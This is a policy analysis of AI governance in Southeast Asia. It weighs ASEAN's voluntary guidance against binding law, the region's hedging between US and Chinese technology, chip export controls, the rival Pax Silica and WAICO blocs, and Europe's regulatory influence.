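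Ballogan's precedent for an AI treaty is ASEAN's 2002 agreement on haze, the smoke from land and forest fires that drifts across borders. The agreement shows that ASEAN can create binding rules about cross-border harm, but Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014. An AI treaty could likewise go years without the country whose participation matters most.

A treaty would also do little about the causes of uneven adoption that Ballogan himself identifies. Promising to inspect high-risk systems would not give a government the AI inspectors it lacks. Money and training would help it more than a new legal duty, although a treaty could require richer members to provide them.

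### Voluntary guidance and binding national laws

The main argument for soft law is that it lets all eleven members take part despite their different capacities and ASEAN's need for consensus. The Lowy Institute's analysis adds that soft law gives less prepared states time to catch up and companies room to experiment. Thailand's experience supports the case for flexibility, since it spent years adapting a law it had modelled on another jurisdiction's.

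Voluntary guidance is also easier to update. The ASEAN Guide left out generative AI in February 2024, and ASEAN added a supplement about a year later. If the Guide had been a treaty, members might have had to negotiate and ratify an amendment to fill that gap while the technology kept changing.

Fong's 2026 study describes an emerging pattern of "umbrella" soft law supported by binding baseline laws, mainly on data protection and cybersecurity. An AI guideline might advise a bank to collect only relevant data, while a data protection law lets a regulator act if the bank collects too much. Brunei followed this pattern in 2025, when it issued a voluntary AI guide that cites the ASEAN Guide as a key source and adopted a binding order on personal data. Brunei's guide is evidence that the ASEAN Guide has influenced at least one member that previously had no AI policy.

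Fong found that Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had yet to implement data protection laws and enforced cybersecurity weakly. People there have the least protection if a company ignores the ASEAN Guide. Malaysia has a data protection act, but it exempts the public sector, as Naidu and kristin point out, so it gives people little protection when the police or a welfare agency uses AI on their data.

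Han-Wei Liu, a law scholar at Singapore Management University, defends the arrangement more strongly. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), he describes ASEAN's guides as a voluntary baseline of shared principles on which members build different national systems. He finds that Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore agree on principles but differ sharply on scope, risk categories, institutions, liability and sandboxes (supervised trials under lighter rules). He thinks this is largely how the "ASEAN Way" was designed to work.

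Liu also argues that having an AI law is a poor measure of a country's ability to govern AI. Singapore may govern AI credibly without one because it has many general and sectoral laws and technically capable regulators. He calls this the "adjacent-law model". He sees the next challenge as making different national systems work together (interoperability), which he does not think requires members to have identical laws. For the hiring company, that could mean Malaysia accepts a test report prepared for Vietnam but keeps its own definition of high risk.

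All four of Liu's countries already have an AI law, a plan for one, or strong regulators. His comparison is good evidence that shared principles can coexist with different laws, but it cannot show that voluntary minimum standards protect people in Myanmar or Timor-Leste. Supporters of binding rules worry most about countries like these.

Voluntary guidance is effective for Singapore's banks because a powerful supervisor issues it. In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed how selected banks managed AI and then published good practices. Kashyap explains that the authority cannot fine a bank for departing from them. However, it licenses and inspects banks, and it may scrutinize a bank more closely if it falls short. The ASEAN Guide has no such supervisor, so its effect depends on whether national regulators adopt it as their own standard.

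Kashyap concludes that governments can make local institutions responsible for the systems they use without waiting for AI laws. A hospital or bank should obtain the supplier's test results, run its own tests on local data and secure a contractual right to stop using a system that fails. This suits countries that import most of their AI, because a local hospital is easier to regulate than a foreign developer. The capacity building that Yeoh and Tan propose would help, since officials would need training to judge such tests. But training alone does not give officials the power to demand them, so the countries without baseline laws would also need legislation.

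Some regional commitments may come through trade. Fong expected the proposed ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement to include a chapter on emerging issues such as AI, which could bring operating standards closer together. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country's plans for chairing ASEAN in 2027 include shared governance toolkits and stronger regional mechanisms for data flows and AI governance, TechNode Global reported. Shared toolkits could make it easier for one country's regulator to trust tests done in another, but each government would still have to agree to accept those tests.

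## Choosing between American, Chinese and European technology and rules

Any laws ASEAN's members pass on AI will apply mostly to technology from the United States or China. Tan argued in 2022 that governments should worry less about which of the two countries a product comes from and more about the rules that apply to it at home. She made the case in a two-part series for EngageMedia, with shorter versions in New Mandala and The Diplomat.

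### Tan's 2022 argument

The first part of the series, EngageMedia's *Geopolitics of AI*, begins with China's Digital Silk Road, a programme for exporting technology such as 5G networks, data centres and smart city systems. China had invested an estimated $79 billion in it by 2019. Tan reports that outside observers feared the Chinese government could read or disrupt data passing through this equipment. Some also expected buyers to import China's methods of political control along with its products.

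She then holds the United States to the same standard. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that an American programme called PRISM routinely collected emails, chats and photos from companies including Google, Facebook and Microsoft. In 2020, the US Senate failed to pass an amendment that would have required a warrant to see Americans' browsing histories. Tan also sees a danger in the business model of American platforms, which track users to predict and shape their behaviour. Sensational and divisive posts hold people's attention, so the platforms have a reason to promote them. She concludes that worries about the Chinese state largely apply to American dominance too, though she does not call the two risks equal.

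Tan then cites some interviewees' point that weak data protection exposes people to local companies as well as foreign ones. She herself concludes that domestic regulation matters more than a supplier's nationality.

Suppose a clinic in Cambodia, which has yet to implement a data protection law, can buy diagnostic software from an American, a Chinese or a Cambodian company. Any of the three might sell the patients' records. A law against such sales would protect patients whichever company the clinic chose, as long as a regulator could enforce it.

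### Digital colonisation

Digital colonisation is the view that foreign control of data and technology repeats colonial patterns of extraction and dependence. For example, a foreign platform might collect data from Indonesian users, train a product on it abroad and sell the product back to Indonesia.

Tan's interviewees agreed that data flows mainly to the United States and China and that depending on the two may put the region at a disadvantage. But they did not favour digital colonisation as the main way to understand Southeast Asia's position. In the second part of the EngageMedia series, Tan reports that they saw a focus on national sovereignty as a distraction from how states and companies work with and against each other. For instance, citizens are worse off when their government buys foreign facial recognition software to watch its critics, even though the government has not lost any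 sovereignty.

One interviewee also opposed data localisation, which restricts the movement of data across borders, arguing that more local control is not necessarily better. This person thought individuals or communities should own their data. A rule that keeps data in the country could even make the data easier for an authoritarian government to obtain.

Tan notes in a footnote that the interviewees usually took "colonisation" to mean one country deliberately encroaching on another's sovereignty. The scholars she cites use the idea more broadly and are concerned with vulnerable populations wherever they live. The interviewees were therefore rejecting a narrower theory than the scholars proposed, and their objection has little force against the broader one.

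### Alibaba and the 5G suppliers

Tan also argues that Southeast Asian states can choose their technology and negotiate over the terms. Her first example is Naughton's 2020 case study of the Chinese company Alibaba in Malaysia. Alibaba's projects there included a digital free trade zone and a smart city system called City Brain. Naughton found that Malaysia gained economic and infrastructural benefits despite concerns about privacy and geopolitics. He advised other countries to make better offers rather than just complain about Chinese projects. The case supports Tan's point about choice, but it does not show that Malaysian law protected the people whose data the projects used.

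Her second example is a study of 5G networks by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute. Laos and Cambodia had the strongest preference for Chinese suppliers, and the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore the weakest. By 2022, the largest suppliers in the region were Huawei and ZTE of China, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden, while American companies had no significant presence.

Telecommunications companies in the region appeared to have diversified their suppliers in 2020, after the United States restricted Chinese technology. The shift might therefore reflect American pressure as much as free choice. The shift was also easier because two European companies sold a good alternative, whereas buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer suppliers.

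### What domestic law cannot prevent

A country's laws have little force against a foreign government, as Tan's own example of PRISM, the American surveillance program, shows. Malaysia can regulate how an American company handles data in Malaysia, but it cannot stop American authorities from ordering the parent company to hand over data. It can reduce the damage by limiting what the company collects. Switching from an American to a Chinese supplier would only change which government could demand access, so Tan's comparison of the two is sound on this point. A trustworthy supplier from a third country might be safer than either.

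Domestic law is even less useful if a foreign government cuts off the technology. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to restrict its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US nationals. The department gave foreign users no warning. It later lifted the order, but customers abroad had learned that they could lose access overnight.

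A rule that followed in November requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US officials fear that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on to China. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, wants to stop these companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import (BIS (2026)).

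Under this rule, chips for a qualifying company headquartered in the United States are exempt from the country-based licence, subject to reporting, even if its data centre is in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company building a data centre there would need the licence. In Indonesia, the Australian company Firmus plans to run 170,000 Nvidia chips on a campus in Batam from early 2027. Firmus would not qualify for the exemption as an Australian company, though having an American customer might qualify it.

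The financial effects may already be large. The Financial Times reported, citing a single source, that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell to stop shipping servers to buyers in the four ASEAN countries. Bloomberg reported that banks had frozen billions of dollars in Asian data centre loans linked to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In an Asia Times commentary, *Southeast Asia's AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, Wong (2026) argues that the region had assumed in its plans that it could sell computing power to both sides.

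The chip rule does not contradict Tan's 2022 conclusion, which was about protecting data and controlling how people use technology. In the same series, she reported the fear that China could disrupt data traffic, but her advice on regulation offered no protection against disruption by either country. A country needs alternatives to protect itself from that. Chinese developers publish many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A ministry that keeps its own copy can keep using the model if relations worsen, although it still needs chips to run it.

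### Leverage now, weakness later

Tan wrote that rivalry between the United States and China may help Southeast Asian countries negotiate better terms and give them more choice in the short term. In the longer term, she expected the two powers' technologies, standards and norms to diverge and multilateral cooperation to decline. Smaller states would then suffer because they lack the negotiating power or enforcement capabilities of a bloc. Efforts to agree on international norms, which can become part of local law, might also fail.

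A footnote in the EngageMedia version attributes the longer-term forecast to her interviews, while the shorter versions omit the footnote and present the forecast as her own. None of the versions gives dates, so it is hard to say when the short term should end.

A health ministry that is still choosing between American and Chinese systems can ask both bidders for a lower price and free training. Ten years later, its records and staff may depend on the system it chose. If the other system uses different standards, switching would be expensive, and the supplier, knowing this, would have less reason to offer good terms.

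The region gained from the rivalry. Elina Noor of the Carnegie Endowment gives examples in APLN's *AI Competition in Southeast Asia*. After the United States passed a law in 2022 to expand its chip industry, Malaysia presented itself as the place to package and test the chips. Vietnam, which is close to China and has low labour costs, attracted more investment from Apple and Samsung. But these gains came mainly from companies spreading their risks, and gave the region little influence over American policy. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put most ASEAN members in a middle tier of countries whose imports of advanced AI technology it would cap. Washington later dropped that system, but the November 2026 rule is also Washington's own decision.

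Too much pressure from the United States could drive Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese AI, according to Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*. Wong and colleagues add that Chinese models are considerably cheaper and that Chinese companies lead in applying AI to manufacturing and logistics. A credible alternative gives a small country some bargaining power, but the threat to switch is weaker where the United States controls the best product, as it does with chips.

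### Pax Silica and WAICO

By 2026, each power had a group for other countries to join. Pax Silica is a US-led group meant to build an AI supply chain that does not depend on China. It started with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described its founding declaration as non-binding.

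The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is a China-led international body based in Shanghai. Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, reports that it had 29 founding members in July 2026. China promised 5,000 training places over five years and centres for applying AI in Southeast Asia and other regions. Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks after the founders, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

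| Group | ASEAN members that signed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Singapore | December 2025 |
| Pax Silica | Philippines | April 2026 |
| WAICO | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | 16 July 2026 |
| WAICO | Brunei, Vietnam | 31 July 2026 |
| No reported signature for either | Thailand, Timor-Leste | – |

Seven members had therefore joined the Chinese group and two the American one. Malaysia and Indonesia were both founding members of WAICO, although Wong and colleagues wrote in September that they had "stayed out of the fray". Joining WAICO does not necessarily mean siding with China. Indonesia's coordinating economics minister, Airlangga Hartarto, said it was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan belonged to both. In late November, Malaysia was still determined to remain neutral, according to The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026).

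Washington may no longer accept partners that also join the Chinese framework. In January, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test". By August, officials had drafted a letter warning partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the letter would tell signatories of Pax Silica and a related statement on AI that they could not also join the Chinese framework. The State Department declined to comment on the draft, and it is unclear whether it sent the letter. Sources told the South China Morning Post that China was also pressing countries to join its group. Dylan Loh, a foreign policy scholar in Singapore, said in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that such pressure was not new, but that the major powers were now more willing to apply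 it publicly.

Signing Pax Silica has brought mixed rewards. The Philippines is to get an industrial zone of about 1,600 hectares with its own power supply and foreign capital. Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* notes that critics worry poorer members will provide minerals and cheap labour while richer ones keep chip design and manufacturing. People in Manila have protested against the initiative. Membership evidently does not guarantee a supply of advanced chips, since Singapore was a founding signatory and was still put on the list of countries that need licences for them.

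Singapore has also kept its links with China. *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* (Shah, 2026) reports that, at the ASEAN summit in Manila in November 2026, Singapore's prime minister called for closer cooperation with China on AI. China has proposed making 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation. Singapore will chair ASEAN that year, so a member of Pax Silica would lead ASEAN while the bloc worked with China.

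### Separate deals

ASEAN's members did not negotiate as a bloc over Pax Silica or WAICO. They also made their own trade agreements with the United States, with important provisions on critical minerals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed theirs in October 2025 and Indonesia in February 2026, according to Simanjuntak's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). She thinks these agreements gave the three countries much of the economic benefit of Pax Silica without formally aligning them with Washington.

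Simanjuntak suggests that a united ASEAN could have asked for more, such as investment in local mineral processing, technology transfers, or a guarantee of notice before the United States cut off access to an AI model. That guarantee would have been valuable in June 2026.

In May 2026, ASEAN's members concluded talks on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which is meant to harmonise digital trade rules across the region. Common standards could give them a shared position in talks with outsiders, but several had already settled their terms with the United States by then. The Philippines and Indonesia produce most of ASEAN's critical minerals, so a joint negotiation would depend heavily on them, but they also have the most to gain from separate deals.

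This fits the longer-term part of Tan's forecast, though the cause is partly different. She expected a split between the two powers' technologies to weaken smaller states that lacked the strength of a bloc. Southeast Asian states already had a bloc, but their interests differed too much for them to use it. The technological split is also incomplete. A former Malaysian trade minister has said that Malaysia's neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Countries that can still buy from both sides have some of the leverage that Tan expected in the short term.

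### Europe's rules and the turn towards acceleration

The EU has had more to offer Southeast Asia in rules than in AI technology. In early 2023, its representatives toured the region to persuade governments to adopt similar rules. Wang writes in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance* that officials in several ASEAN states replied that the EU was moving too fast, before anyone fully understood AI's risks and benefits. A year later, ASEAN endorsed its voluntary guide, which Wang likens to the US framework for managing AI risk. She reports that Meta, IBM and Google received a draft for comment, but there is no public sign that any Chinese company did.

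European ideas still influenced both the ASEAN Guide and Thailand's draft AI law. Vietnam's law, like the EU's, places stricter duties on riskier systems, but this similarity alone does not show that its drafters copied the EU's law. Governments also have their own reasons to want binding rules. In January 2024, the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives said his country would propose a legal framework to ASEAN in 2026. Wang links the plan to fears for the country's outsourcing industry, where generative AI could replace an estimated 1.6 million workers.

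By 2025, Tan thought the EU was moving away from stricter regulation. Yeoh and Tan saw this as part of that year's turn towards "acceleration". They cited the EU's commitment at the Paris summit to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI and its decision to drop the liability directive. They placed both in a wider race, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a free model that was comparable to American ones and cost a fraction as much to train.

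The evidence supports a change of emphasis more than a retreat from regulation. A government can invest in AI and regulate it at the same time, and dropping the liability proposal did not repeal the AI Act. Later events fit the idea of a retreat somewhat better. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that the EU had joined Pax Silica by June 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that thirty-five countries also signed a separate declaration under the initiative that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation. But Vietnam's AI law took effect that year and Malaysia continued to draft one, so the shift did not extend to all of Southeast Asia.

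Rachel Gong, not Tan, wrote KRI's article *Malaysia's Role in Global AI Governance* in response to the same Paris summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which sixty other countries signed. Gong pointed out that only four months earlier, the United States and ASEAN had made a joint statement committing them to safe and trustworthy AI and to compatible approaches to governing it. She doubted whether the United States would still provide the help with training, research and technology described in the statement.

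Gong argued that if the United States did not consider AI governance important, countries such as Malaysia should play a bigger part in it. She advised Malaysia to form alliances with like-minded countries and work through regional bodies, because it might not be heard at a summit dominated by richer states. Malaysia has since become a founding member of WAICO, where it will have to make itself heard alongside China.
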